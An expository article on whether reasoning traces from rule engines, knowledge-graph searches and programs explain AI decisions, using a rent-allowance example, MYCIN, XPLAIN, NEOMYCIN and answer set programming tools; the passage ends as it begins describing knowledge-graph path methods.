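# Reasoning traces from rules, knowledge graphs and programs as explanations of AI systems

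## What a reasoning trace records

A reasoning trace is a record of the steps that part of a computer system took to reach one output. Systems that work on explicit symbols can keep this record easily because each step is a discrete, named operation, such as applying a rule, following a link or comparing two numbers. Developers often present the trace as the explanation of what the system did. How good an explanation it is depends largely on what the reader wants to know, and even a complete trace can answer some questions but not others.

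### Symbols, neural networks and systems that use both

*Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), defines symbolic AI as AI that manipulates discrete entities people can read, such as logical statements, rules and graphs. A symbolic component is any part of a system that does this by stated operations. Examples include a rule engine, which applies if-then rules to stored facts; an interpreter, which runs a computer program step by step; and a search through a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph holds facts as triples (entity, relation, entity), which form a graph because the same entity appears in many of them.

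A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. The largest networks have trillions of weights. What a network has learned is spread across its weights, and no single weight stands for a fact or a rule. A language model is a very large neural network trained to continue text, and this training is enough for it to answer questions, write letters and produce programs.

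A system can combine neural and symbolic parts. Often a neural network turns raw input such as a photograph into symbols, which a rule engine then processes. In other systems, a language model calls a symbolic tool when the task needs one. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that current models already use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers in this way. A symbolic procedure can also call a network, as when a game-playing program's search uses one to evaluate positions.

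### One claim, three traces

Suppose a town pays a rent allowance to residents who earn less than €1,500 a month. Mara lives there and earns €1,200. She sends in a scan of her payslip, a neural network reads her earnings from it, and a symbolic component works out that the town should pay her the allowance. That component could be a graph search, a rule engine or a program, and each produces a different kind of trace.

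A graph search leaves a path, which is a chain of triples linking the entity in the question to the answer:

```
Mara --lives in--> Northfield --pays--> rent allowance
```

This chain covers residence but not income. Income needs a separate chain, through a node such as "earns under 1,500". A path only follows links that already exist, so an earlier step must have compared Mara's income with the limit and linked her to that node. Even with both chains, a reader cannot see that the town requires both conditions rather than just one.

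A rule engine leaves a rule trace, which lists the rules it applied and the facts each one used. People often draw it as a proof tree, with the conclusion at the top and the evidence beneath:

```
Grant the allowance to Mara              (rule R1)
|-- Mara is resident                     (fact, residents' register)
|-- Mara earns under the limit           (rule R2)
    |-- Mara earns 1,200 a month         (fact, payslip)
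    |-- The limit is 1,500 a month       (fact, town regulation)

R1: IF resident AND earns under the limit THEN grant
R2: IF income is less than the limit THEN earns under the limit
```

Here the "and" is visible. A program leaves an execution log, the record of the operations it ran, with their inputs and outputs:

```
1  read resident(Mara)      -> true
2  read income(Mara)        -> 1200
3  read limit               -> 1500
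4  less_than(1200, 1500)    -> true
5  and(true, true)          -> true
6  return                   -> grant
```

The log records the order of events and the actual values, but it doesn't state the rule. Line 5, for example, combines two true values with no mention of a policy. The log also contains only the steps the program ran. If the programmer made the program stop at the first failed condition, the log for a non-resident ends soon after line 1, and nobody can tell from it whether her claim would also have failed because of her income.

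### Five questions about the same record

A claimant, a caseworker and an auditor may ask different questions about Mara's trace: what happened, whether the answer depended on the steps shown, whether a person can follow those steps, why they are the right steps, and how the system would behave in other cases. Much of the confusion about explanation comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

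The log is best at showing what happened. A system has traceability if people can follow each output back through recorded steps to its inputs. The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), refers to relationships between entities, "especially entities having a predecessor-successor relationship to one another". *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends traceability to design choices, data and the people responsible. Mara's log meets the narrower definition but not the wider one, because it doesn't record who set the limit or when the town last edited R1.

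Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output, so a trace's faithfulness depends on whether the answer relied on those steps. (Research on language models also uses the word for a different property, agreement between an output and the text the model received, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out.) When a symbolic component is considered alone, its trace is almost automatically faithful. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) calls a symbolic process trace "faithful by construction" and contrasts it with a language model's rationale, which is reconstructed after the fact.

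*Moxia* (2026), which describes a system for mathematics, shows how a designer can ensure that a trace contains only steps the system took. Each routine returns its answer with an ordered list of the transformations it performed. A separate component turns the list into prose. It has no access to the problem and no model of its own, so it cannot add a step that didn't happen. When a language model writes out its reasoning, by contrast, the same process generates both the text and the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) concludes that researchers have to test whether the written steps contributed to the answer.

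But the guarantee covers only the component that produced the trace. Suppose the town gives Mara's covering letter and the proof tree to a language model, which writes the decision. The tree is still a true record of what the rule engine did, but the model may have granted the allowance because the letter was moving. One way to find out is a perturbation test, which changes the material the explanation cites and checks whether the output changes. The town could raise Mara's income to €1,700, run the engine again, and see whether the model still grants the allowance.

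Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a similar test called erasure, in which the tester deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and expects the answer to change. Erasure assumes that the parts contribute independently of one another, an assumption the paper states but does not endorse. This assumption can easily fail. If the town also pays every pensioner regardless of income, and Mara is 70, then raising her income leaves the grant in place even though the engine used R1 the first time. An unchanged answer is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not prove that the trace is unfaithful.

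Whether a person can follow the steps depends on the person and on the record, since almost nobody can follow six thousand lines. An explanation is plausible if its steps seem reasonable to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So neither people's approval nor their success shows that an explanation is faithful.

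The rationale for a rule or step is the reason it is correct to use, as distinct from the fact that the system used it. Sound logic does not supply that reason. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates faithfulness from validity, which means that the intermediate steps are themselves correct. A checker can establish validity by redoing the arithmetic or verifying a proof. If a clerk had typed a limit of 15,000 instead of 1,500, the trace would still be faithful and every inference in it would still follow, but the town would be paying people it never meant to pay. Some definitions of traceability do include a rationale. A technical report cited in *From Traceability to Justifiability* calls for each element of a software product to establish "its reason for existing", but the paper objects that nothing in the traced record shows whether that reason is good.

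Mara's trace lets a reader see a good deal about her claim, but not what the system does with other claimants, such as somebody who moved out last week or whose payslip is missing. A system is transparent when the people concerned can understand how and why the whole system behaves as it does. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "transparency" can refer either to properties of a system or to what people are in a position to know about it. The definition used here is of the second kind, and is deliberately demanding. Ananny and Crawford (2016) warn in *Seeing without Knowing* that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works.

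### How much transparency one run can give

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel 2020), a paper in the philosophy of science, describes this gap more precisely by distinguishing three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns any input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, including how its parts interact. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data it used. Creel argues that a person can have any of the three without the others. For example, an official may know the allowance policy thoroughly but not know how the software implements it.

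A trace falls under run transparency. Creel's argument for keeping the categories of transparency separate starts from accounts on which a system is transparent if a person can step through its calculations from input to output. She objects that tracing one path is not enough, since the only traceable path might be a failure that immediately produces an error message. Tracing every path would be better, but the possible inputs are infinite, so nobody could know they had finished without already having a map of the system's parts and their relations. Checking a long program line by line could also take more than a human lifetime.

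A trace can give run transparency at most, and it usually gives less, because Creel's notion includes things that logs usually omit. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes. Risk scores for defendants may rest on arrest counts that policing has skewed by race, which people discover by learning how the data were collected. Line 2 of Mara's log would show no sign of a problem if the payslip were forged, or if the network had misread 4,200 as 1,200.

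Every log also leaves out detail below some level. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that were unknown in their field. A log of only each call to a package and the number it returned would have shown nothing unusual.

Mara's proof tree does not meet Creel's definition of functional transparency, which requires knowledge of how the algorithm works as a whole. The tree contains two of the algorithm's rules, R1 and R2, but it does not show whether R1 is the only rule for granting the allowance or whether some exception overrides it. One could fairly argue that the tree still gives some functional transparency, because Creel credits LIME with "a type of functional transparency" for a single decision. LIME is a tool that probes an opaque classifier around one prediction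 and lists the few factors that counted most, and by the same standard a rule in the tree is a fragment of the algorithm.

The distinctions in Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) concern models that learn from data, but they transfer fairly well to symbolic systems. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it settles on a unique solution. The meaning of this last term has since changed, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to the mathematical process from input to output.

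Lipton notes that the size of a decision tree, which sorts cases by a sequence of tests, can grow much faster than the length of any one route through it, so simulatability might refer either to the whole model or to a single prediction. A full tree of yes-or-no tests twenty levels deep contains over a million tests (2^20 − 1) but puts each case through only twenty. Every trace from it is short and readable, but nobody could follow the whole tree. Lipton therefore denies that rule-based systems are interpretable by nature, and thinks an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

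### The claim that symbolic systems explain themselves

Many researchers make a serious case for the opposite view. Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that even long arguments from a system built on explicit knowledge can be trustworthy and interpretable, because "the full step-by-step line of reasoning is always available" and auditors can check where each piece of knowledge came from. They contrast this with the case of a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer and received a convincing reference to a journal article that did not exist. A rule engine that records its sources has a real advantage when someone asks where an answer came from.

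A bare trace, however, does not meet Lenat and Marcus's own standard of explanation. A trustworthy system, they write, should be able to answer a series of "Why is that?" questions until it reaches first principles or given facts, and should fit its answer to what the user already knows. Mara can learn from the trace that she qualifies because of R1, but the only reason it contains for the €1,500 limit is "town regulation". To go further, somebody would have to add the reasons behind the regulation to the system. Lenat and Marcus also acknowledge that reasoning is far too slow in a logic expressive enough for anything people can say in English, so most symbolic systems use something less expressive, such as a knowledge graph. They present Cyc, a large reasoning system, as having overcome that trade-off.

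Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024) put the claim into practice in *Explaining Explaining*, with a demonstration in which two simulated robots look for a man's lost keys. Panels on the screen show how each robot has interpreted the request, what is on its agenda and, in plain English, the reasoning behind its next move. The panels leave out whatever machine learning controls, including how the robots move and how they search a space. The designers accept this because they use machine learning only for work that, in their view, users do not need explained.

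Other researchers sympathetic to symbolic methods qualify the claim that these methods are explainable. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, say that modern reasoning systems can hardly be called explainable just because they are symbolic, though they suspect such systems are easier to understand than learned ones. Stan and colleagues write that symbolic reasoning "tends to be transparent" but that comprehension depends on the size of the rules, their logical form and the names in them. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about neural models, advise treating any claim of inherent interpretability as unproven until someone tests it, which seems right for combined systems too.

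Marra and colleagues regard systems that combine networks with symbolic reasoning as typically interpretable by design when the reasoning is of bounded complexity and both parts attach the same meaning to the symbols. The explanations are then faithful to the symbolic computation, but they do not explain how the network produced its symbols. In Mara's case, they would not explain how the network produced the figure of 1,200, on which the whole claim depends.

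## Rule traces and the reasons they leave out

A rule engine working alone is the most favourable case for traces, because it draws conclusions from facts without a neural network and a reader can check every inference. Researchers have about fifty years of experience with such engines. Much of what they know about explaining them comes from one medical program, MYCIN, and from an attempt to teach students with its rules.

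### Backward chaining

In forward chaining, a rule engine starts from the facts and applies every rule whose conditions hold, until nothing new follows. In backward chaining, it starts from the question. To decide whether to grant Mara's allowance, the engine searches for rules that conclude "grant" and finds R1. R1's two conditions then become goals. No rule concludes "resident", so the engine checks the residents' register. For "earns under the limit" it finds R2, which needs her income and the limit, and it looks up both. R2 succeeds, so R1 succeeds and the engine concludes "grant". If neither a rule nor a stored fact settles a goal, the engine can prompt the user for the answer.

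MYCIN, a rule-based system that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its rules came from medical experts, and most carried a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the conclusion follows. Under one rule, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), then it is Neisseria with certainty 0.8.

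*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes how MYCIN departed from the simple procedure above. When a rule depended on whether the infection was meningitis, the program tried every rule that could help identify the infection, not only those about meningitis. A doctor could therefore face a long series of questions whose purpose was far from obvious, and needed some way to ask what they were for.

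### WHY and HOW

As it worked, MYCIN built a record that its designers called the history tree. Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that each node held a goal and how the program had pursued it, either by asking the user or by trying rules. For each rule, the tree recorded whether it had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. When a rule's condition raised a new goal, MYCIN placed that goal beneath the one the rule served. The doctor could type WHY to move up the tree and HOW to move down it.

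Their example concerns a bacterium from a patient's blood. As its fifteenth question, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. In plainer English than the program's own, the relevant branch of the tree looked like this:

```
What is the organism?                          (goal)
|-- Rule 3 needs the organism's category
    |-- What is its category?                  (goal)
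        |-- Rule 37 needs four facts
            |-- Gram stain is negative         (doctor, question 11)
            |-- Shape is a rod                 (established)
            |-- Grows with or without oxygen   (rule 27, certainty 0.8)
            |-- Caught outside hospital?       (question 15, still open)
```

MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and printed rule 37 with the three established conditions separated from the open one. Under this rule, if the infection was caught outside hospital, the organism belonged with certainty 0.8 to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up a level and replied that rule 3 used the category to identify the organism, by comparing it with the known members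 of that category.

The doctor then moved down the tree by using HOW on individual conditions. For the condition about oxygen, the program cited rule 27, which had given certainty 0.8 to an organism that grows with or without oxygen and 0.2 to one that cannot grow in it. For the gram stain, it answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question. Every path down the tree ends like this, at something the program took from outside.

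The commands were simple because their meanings were narrow. Clancey notes that, inside the program, WHY meant "which rule contains this goal, and what does that rule draw conclusions about?" A doctor who wanted to know why infections caught outside hospital suggest this family of bacteria would only have been shown rule 37 again.

MYCIN could also answer some questions about what it had not concluded. Scott and colleagues explain that when a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it looked for the rules that would have led to that diagnosis and reported why they had failed. It could do this because its history tree kept the failed rules, whereas a proof tree contains only the successful ones.

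### Proof trees and support graphs in later engines

Datalog is a language for writing if-then rules over a database. Its engines usually work forward from known facts and store their conclusions, so explaining a conclusion means searching back for a rule and facts that yield it. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (2019) describes how the Soufflé engine does this on demand. The user picks a conclusion, the engine finds a rule and its supporting facts, and the user can expand any of those facts in turn to build a proof tree. In tests on analyses of Java programs, queries took less than a millisecond per node of the tree on average.

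The trees already held over 15,000 nodes when cut off at 20 levels. Full trees can be more than 200 levels high, and the paper considers those intractable both to compute and to understand. A user can therefore get an immediate justification for any single step, but nobody could read the full tree.

Answer set programming moves further away from a record of steps. The programmer writes rules that define what counts as a solution, and a solver searches for answer sets, which are sets of statements that satisfy the rules and contain nothing the rules fail to support. A program may have one answer set, several or none. The solver's search is full of guesses and retreats that would mean little to a reader, so explanation tools tend to ignore it and show how the rules support the finished answer set. (Some researchers also abstract the program itself to make it easier to follow.)

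One way to show this is with a support graph, as defined in *Comparing Non-minimal Semantics for Disjunction in Answer Set Programming* (2025). Its nodes are the statements in the solution, each labelled with a different rule. That rule must conclude the statement, and all the rule's conditions must hold in the solution. Arrows run into each node from exactly those statements that its rule requires to be true.

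A support graph counts as an explanation only if it contains no cycles. Suppose Northfield treats people as resident if their partner is resident, and Mara and her partner Tom are both on the register. A graph could then use Tom's residence to support Mara's, and Mara's to support Tom's. Each step follows the rules, but this circular support doesn't establish that either of them is resident.

*A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presents xclingo, a tool that turns such derivations into text. The programmer annotates rules with phrases in comment lines, so an ordinary solver still accepts the program. The tool translates the annotations into extra rules, runs the solver, and assembles the phrases into a tree. For Mara, the tree might have "Mara receives the allowance" at the top, with "Mara lives in Northfield" and "Mara earns less than the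 limit" beneath it.

A tree of this kind need not be a trace. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) starts from a finished answer set and constructs a second program, whose answer sets correspond one to one with the explanations of the first. Each explanation is faithful to the rules because every step follows from them, but it does not record how the solver reached the answer, which may have been by a quite different route.

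### Several derivations, and conclusions from absence

If Mara is 70 and Northfield pays every pensioner, two rules support granting her the allowance. Each gives a correct explanation, but Mara needs both to know whether she would lose the allowance after a pay rise. The number of explanations can grow quickly. If ten statements in an answer set each have two supporting rules, and no combination creates a cycle, there are 2^10 = 1,024 explanations. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for answer set programming, mentions variants that return the shortest explanation tree or a chosen number of different ones. Someone who sees only the shortest tree cannot tell how many others there were.

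In MYCIN, several derivations could contribute to the same answer. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, three rules brought the certainty that an organism was E. coli to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74, and the doctor had separately suggested E. coli with certainty 0.3. When the doctor asked the program how it had reached this conclusion, it listed all four contributions. Listing only one would have misrepresented the basis for the 0.74.

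Conclusions that rest on the absence of a fact cause a different difficulty. Suppose Northfield excludes homeowners:

```
R1: IF resident AND earns under the limit AND NOT owns a home
    THEN grant

resident ----------------+
                         +--> grant  (R1)
earns under the limit ---+
```

In answer set programming, "not owns a home" holds if the answer set does not contain the statement that Mara owns a home. But the arrows in a support graph come only from statements that a rule requires to be true, so the graph does not show that this statement is missing. A reader sees Mara's residence and income, but not that the program treated her as not owning a home because it found no entry for one. The graph would look the same if the town had loaded the wrong property register.

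MYCIN also had rules that drew conclusions from missing information. One rule applied when the program did not know how an organism responded to oxygen and the culture was more than two days old. It gave a certainty of 0.5 to each of two types of organism. Clancey explains that if nothing has grown yet, the organism may be slow-growing. Nothing in the rule's wording indicates this reason, and MYCIN had to try all the ordinary rules before using rules of this kind.

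Explanations of why a statement is absent matter most to people whose claims fail. According to *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, xclingo can explain only statements that are in the answer set, so a neighbour who does not qualify for the grant gets no tree showing why. *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, 2023) describes xASP2, which also explains why a statement is not in an answer set, using a graph that starts from as few assumptions as the system can find. This is closer to what MYCIN did with its failed rules, and to what a refused claimant would want.

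### The tetracycline rule

All these methods show how a conclusion follows from the rules, but Clancey asked why anyone should accept the rules. He had built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and had expected MYCIN's explanation facility to do much of the teaching. It could help students very little. His analysis of the reasons, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1983, is still one of the fullest accounts of what a rule trace omits.

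His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A trace can show that this rule fired, but not that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, or that people mind having black teeth, because none of this is in the program. MYCIN can reach the right decision without these facts because the steps between the child's age and the decision are the same for every child.

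The omission matters when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule also knows when to break it, since tetracycline will not kill the child but the infection might. Clancey also recalls a type of meningitis, normally caught in the San Joaquin Valley, that appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after freak winds carried the organisms there. Unlike people who understood how the disease spread, a program that held only the usual associations could not make sense of these cases.

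When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively. They mostly reached decisions without the steps missing from MYCIN's rules. Adding those steps would have made the rules easier to understand but the program a less accurate picture of expert reasoning.

A causal explanation also has no natural end. The account of tetracycline could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey thinks an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already accept, such as the idea that doctors should avoid drugs with undesirable effects on the body. But an explanation can satisfy people and still be wrong. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid indicates bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists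 have discredited that account, though it still works as a memory aid.

Some rules need much less explanation. MYCIN had a rule that a male patient is not pregnant, and others that followed from a definition or from the known properties of a class of organisms. Clancey considers it enough to say what kind of rule each of these is. A bare trace is least adequate for rules about causes.

### Clause order and hidden strategy

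Clancey's other complaint concerns the shape of the rules. One of them, slightly simplified, deals with alcoholism:

```
IF   the infection is meningitis
AND  the evidence is only circumstantial
AND  the meningitis is bacterial
AND  the patient is over 17
AND  the patient is an alcoholic
THEN the cause may be pneumococcus (0.3) or E. coli (0.2)
```

The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but it determines what a backward-chaining engine does next. The opening conditions of this rule make MYCIN determine whether the infection is meningitis, and then whether it is bacterial, before it considers particular organisms. Forty rules follow a similar pattern, and together they make the program work from the general diagnosis to the specific one. This strategy is sensible, but nobody had stated it explicitly in the program.

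The age condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks alcohol. Only the last condition is evidence for these bacteria. A trace prints all five in the same way, so a student cannot tell which line is medical evidence, which prevents a silly question, and which controls the program.

The order in which MYCIN tried its rules, on the other hand, had no medical reason. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it considered alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (a similar rule, 543). A student watching the questions could easily look for a reason where there was none and miss the real strategy in the order of the conditions.

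Clancey found that rewriting the rules to include the causal steps would often make them bad at diagnosis. A doctor can rarely observe how a bacterium entered the body, and more often infers the route from the diagnosis. A program that tried to confirm each causal step before moving on would pursue goals it could not settle. He concluded that the causal knowledge has to be stored alongside the rules, partly duplicating them.

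He tested the idea with a small program that related MYCIN's forty rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to a standard account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule above, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and that an alcoholic patient is more susceptible to infection. Readers still had to know for themselves that pneumococcus normally lives in the throat, and that it travels in the blood from the lungs to the lining of the brain.

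### Keeping the reasons: XPLAIN

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, came to a similar view through a program at MIT that advised on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which it could explain from its code, but others asked why reducing the dose was a good idea, and it could not explain that. A few were unsure what the program's own questions meant, for example whether a patient's kidney function is "stable" if it is poor but not changing.

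The program could report that it had set a reduction factor of 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high, but not that high calcium makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. Its traces also included bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to a list of reasons for reduction, which Swartout thought more likely to confuse a physician than to help. He compared the program to a cook who can follow a recipe and bake a good cake without knowing why it includes baking powder. A programmer needs the reasons while writing the program, but the program can run without them.

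His remedy was XPLAIN, a system that writes the advice program and records how it did so. Its program-writing component starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals until it reaches basic operations. It draws on a domain model, which holds causal facts about the heart and the drug, and on domain principles, which are general methods. Each method has a goal, a pattern of facts that makes it appropriate, and the steps to take.

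One principle deals with avoiding drug poisoning. Its pattern is a finding that causes a dangerous change the drug also causes, and its method is to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding. The writing component searches the domain model for matches. Low potassium fits because, like digitalis, it makes parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker more likely to set the beat, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. High calcium also fits, so the component writes a check for each. It also has to determine what to do when a patient has both, which in this case is to reduce the dose twice.

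The tree of goals that remains, called the refinement structure, links each step of the finished program to the principle behind it. When the program asks for a potassium level and the doctor types "why", XPLAIN finds the principle and puts the matching facts into English. The doctor learns that low potassium and digitalis increase the same risk, so the program will lower the dose if potassium is low. The old program could answer a similar question about calcium only by saying that it was checking sensitivities as a step towards beginning therapy. Swartout attributes the improvement mainly to the extra record, because the routines that produced the English had changed little.

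### Making the strategy explicit: NEOMYCIN

XPLAIN's main contribution was explaining the reason for a step. Clancey reworked MYCIN into NEOMYCIN to make the plan behind the steps explicit. That plan had been implicit in the order of the rules' conditions, and he rewrote it as metarules, which are rules about how to use other rules. The metarules do not mention particular diseases. For example, one is to pursue a hypothesis's unusual causes, if it has any. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up the organisms labeled as unusual causes in its disease hierarchy and considers each in turn.

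MYCIN had used narrower metarules earlier. For a pelvic abscess, one metarule favoured trying rules about the Enterobacteriaceae before rules about a different group of bacteria. This order was good, but the metarule left out the principle behind it, which is to consider common causes first. A student could learn this order and still not know what to do about any other infection.

*Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of explanation in such systems, gives an example of the difference. When a user asks the reason for a question about whether a patient has been in hospital recently, NEOMYCIN can reply that it is completing its picture of the case by looking into past medical history, whereas MYCIN would print a rule.

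Southwick sorts explanations into three kinds, which he illustrates with a program that diagnoses cars. The right-hand column applies the same scheme to Mara, with invented reasons:

| Kind | A clogged fuel filter | Mara's allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The engine spluttered, and a rule links that to the filter | R1 applied, because she is resident and earns under the limit |
| Strategic | The program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there | The engine checked residence first because the register is quick to search |
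| Deep | A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor | People who earn more than €1,500 can usually afford a Northfield rent |

Once a rule engine has run, it has all the information needed for a trace explanation. But strategic and deep explanations require someone to add knowledge that the engine doesn't need to run.

### What the remedies cost

Adding that knowledge was laborious. To build NEOMYCIN, Clancey needed many hours with the people who originally wrote MYCIN's rules just to find out what the rules and their conditions were for. He also warned that the method can turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his own knowledge", who may need considerable help with the task.

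XPLAIN needs a new causal model and new principles for each field of medicine, though the components that write the program and produce the English can stay the same. In 1981 it reproduced major portions of the old digitalis program, but not all of it, and covered only three of the factors that make patients sensitive to the drug. Swartout had set aside several hard problems in automatic programming, including how to backtrack from a dead end. He had originally planned to build the records by hand because he feared automatic programming was too difficult. He came to suspect that once a system holds enough knowledge to explain a program properly, having it write the program is not much harder. His partial reconstruction of one program is modest evidence for this conjecture.

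The remedies also leave out some reasons. Clancey admits that some of NEOMYCIN's metarules were in an arbitrary order because he had no theory of how they should relate to one another. NEOMYCIN also did not use the biology that justified its medical rules. XPLAIN did contain causal facts, but no explanations for them, so it could not tell a doctor why low potassium affects the heartbeat.

### Whether a stored reason is more than text

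A printed rationale is sometimes just more text that somebody typed in. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe a prototype that explains conclusions by following chains of causes. Its builders could attach a short written justification to a step they chose not to break down further. Wallis and Shortliffe point out, for instance, that MYCIN's rule for treating serious Pseudomonas infections with two drugs omits the reason, which is that each drug strengthens the other's effect. A sentence could easily supply that reason, but the program would behave the same without it.

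Swartout calls such material canned text, and objects that people can change a program and its text separately, so the two may no longer match. Somebody also has to foresee every question users will ask.

The steps in a program generated by XPLAIN depend on the reasons it prints for them, as a perturbation test would show. If someone deleted the link between calcium and the heartbeat from the domain model and generated the program again, the calcium check would disappear, because calcium would no longer fit the pattern. Deleting a canned sentence, by contrast, would not change the program's advice. However, the dependence is only between the domain model and the program, so if the model were wrong about the heart, XPLAIN would produce a bad step and print an incorrect reason for it.

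Clancey later changed his mind about what a rationale should be. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he still defends separating strategy, structure and supporting knowledge. But he no longer sees a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct, since people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. He prefers a design rationale, which records what was wrong with the previous version when people used it.

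This seems a better fit for Mara's case than a causal model, because people chose the €1,500 limit. A useful rationale might record that the council raised it from €1,300 because rents had gone up and people in work were being evicted. An official who read that when rents were falling would know to reconsider the limit. Someone has to write such a rationale, which is awkward for rules that a program has mined from a knowledge graph. A rationale also would not make a rule lawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme used income averaging to raise welfare debts without a legal basis, and a trace of that calculation could have been as tidy as Mara's.

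### What rule engines adopted

Commercial products of the time mostly kept the rule trace and left out causal models and strategies. Southwick reports that many packages for building expert systems offered minor variations on HOW and WHY, though one of them, KEE, added sophisticated diagrams of the knowledge base and its inferences. He attributes this to the packages' need to be general. A supplier can build one routine that records rule applications in any field, but the people who build each system have to supply its causal models and strategies, and the packages were not designed to capture them.

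In 2020, Čyras and colleagues described a second generation of expert systems that did offer strategic explanations, and later efforts to provide deep ones. They also cited critics who find that machine reasoning systems still do too little to justify their individual inferences.

The recent research tools discussed above (Soufflé, xclingo and xASP2) still show how conclusions follow from a finished set of rules. Unlike XPLAIN, none of them generates the rules from a model of the subject. Southwick's account of commercial packages is thirty-five years old, so it is weak evidence about the rule engines that companies and governments buy today.

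The closest thing to a rationale in these tools is the message an xclingo programmer can attach to a rule, which *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* describes as a natural-language annotation. These messages improve on the canned text of 1981 in one respect, because xclingo selects and arranges them according to an actual derivation, but the programmer still writes them. If Northfield's programmer attached the reason for the €1,500 limit to R2, and the town later changed the limit but not the message, Mara would receive a correct derivation with an outdated reason.

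## Knowledge-graph paths, and whether they explain the answer

People wrote the rules in MYCIN and its successors, so a user could ask those people for their reasons. A system that answers questions from a knowledge graph usually finds its own connections among the stored facts. It shows the user a path through these facts, and developers often present this path as the explanation. Most paths have only two or three links, so they are easy to read.

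A readable path may not explain the answer. Researchers have found many cases where the system followed a path that is a bad reason for its answer, and many where it displayed a path that is a good reason but played no part in producing the answer.

### Three ways to find a path

Much of the research is about filling gaps in the graph. A program is given an entity and a relation, such as (Bob Seger, instrument, ?), and has to supply the missing entity. Many programs do this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent entities and relations, and produce no path.

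MINERVA (2018) trains an agent to walk through the graph, starting at the entity in the query. At each step, a neural network scores the links that lead out of the current node, and the agent follows one of them. The node where it stops, usually after at most three steps, is its answer. During training, the agent makes many walks for queries with known answers. Walks that end at the right node receive a reward, which makes similar choices more likely. To answer a new query, MINERVA keeps many promising walks at once and ranks the nodes where they end.

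AnyBURL (2019) mines rules instead. It looks for chains of links that tend to occur alongside a given relation, and replaces the particular entities with variables. Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, give an example of such a rule:

```
instrument(X, Y)  <-  occupation(X, A)  AND  uses(A, Y)
```

One rule is that X plays Y if X's occupation is A and people in that occupation use Y. A rule's confidence is roughly the share of cases meeting its conditions in which the graph also contains its conclusion. If 200 pairs of X and Y meet the conditions, and the graph lists Y as X's instrument for 150 of them, the confidence is 0.75. When asked which instrument Sheryl Crow plays, the program matches the rule to the graph, finds that she is a guitarist and that guitarists use guitars, and answers "guitar". The matched triples form the path.

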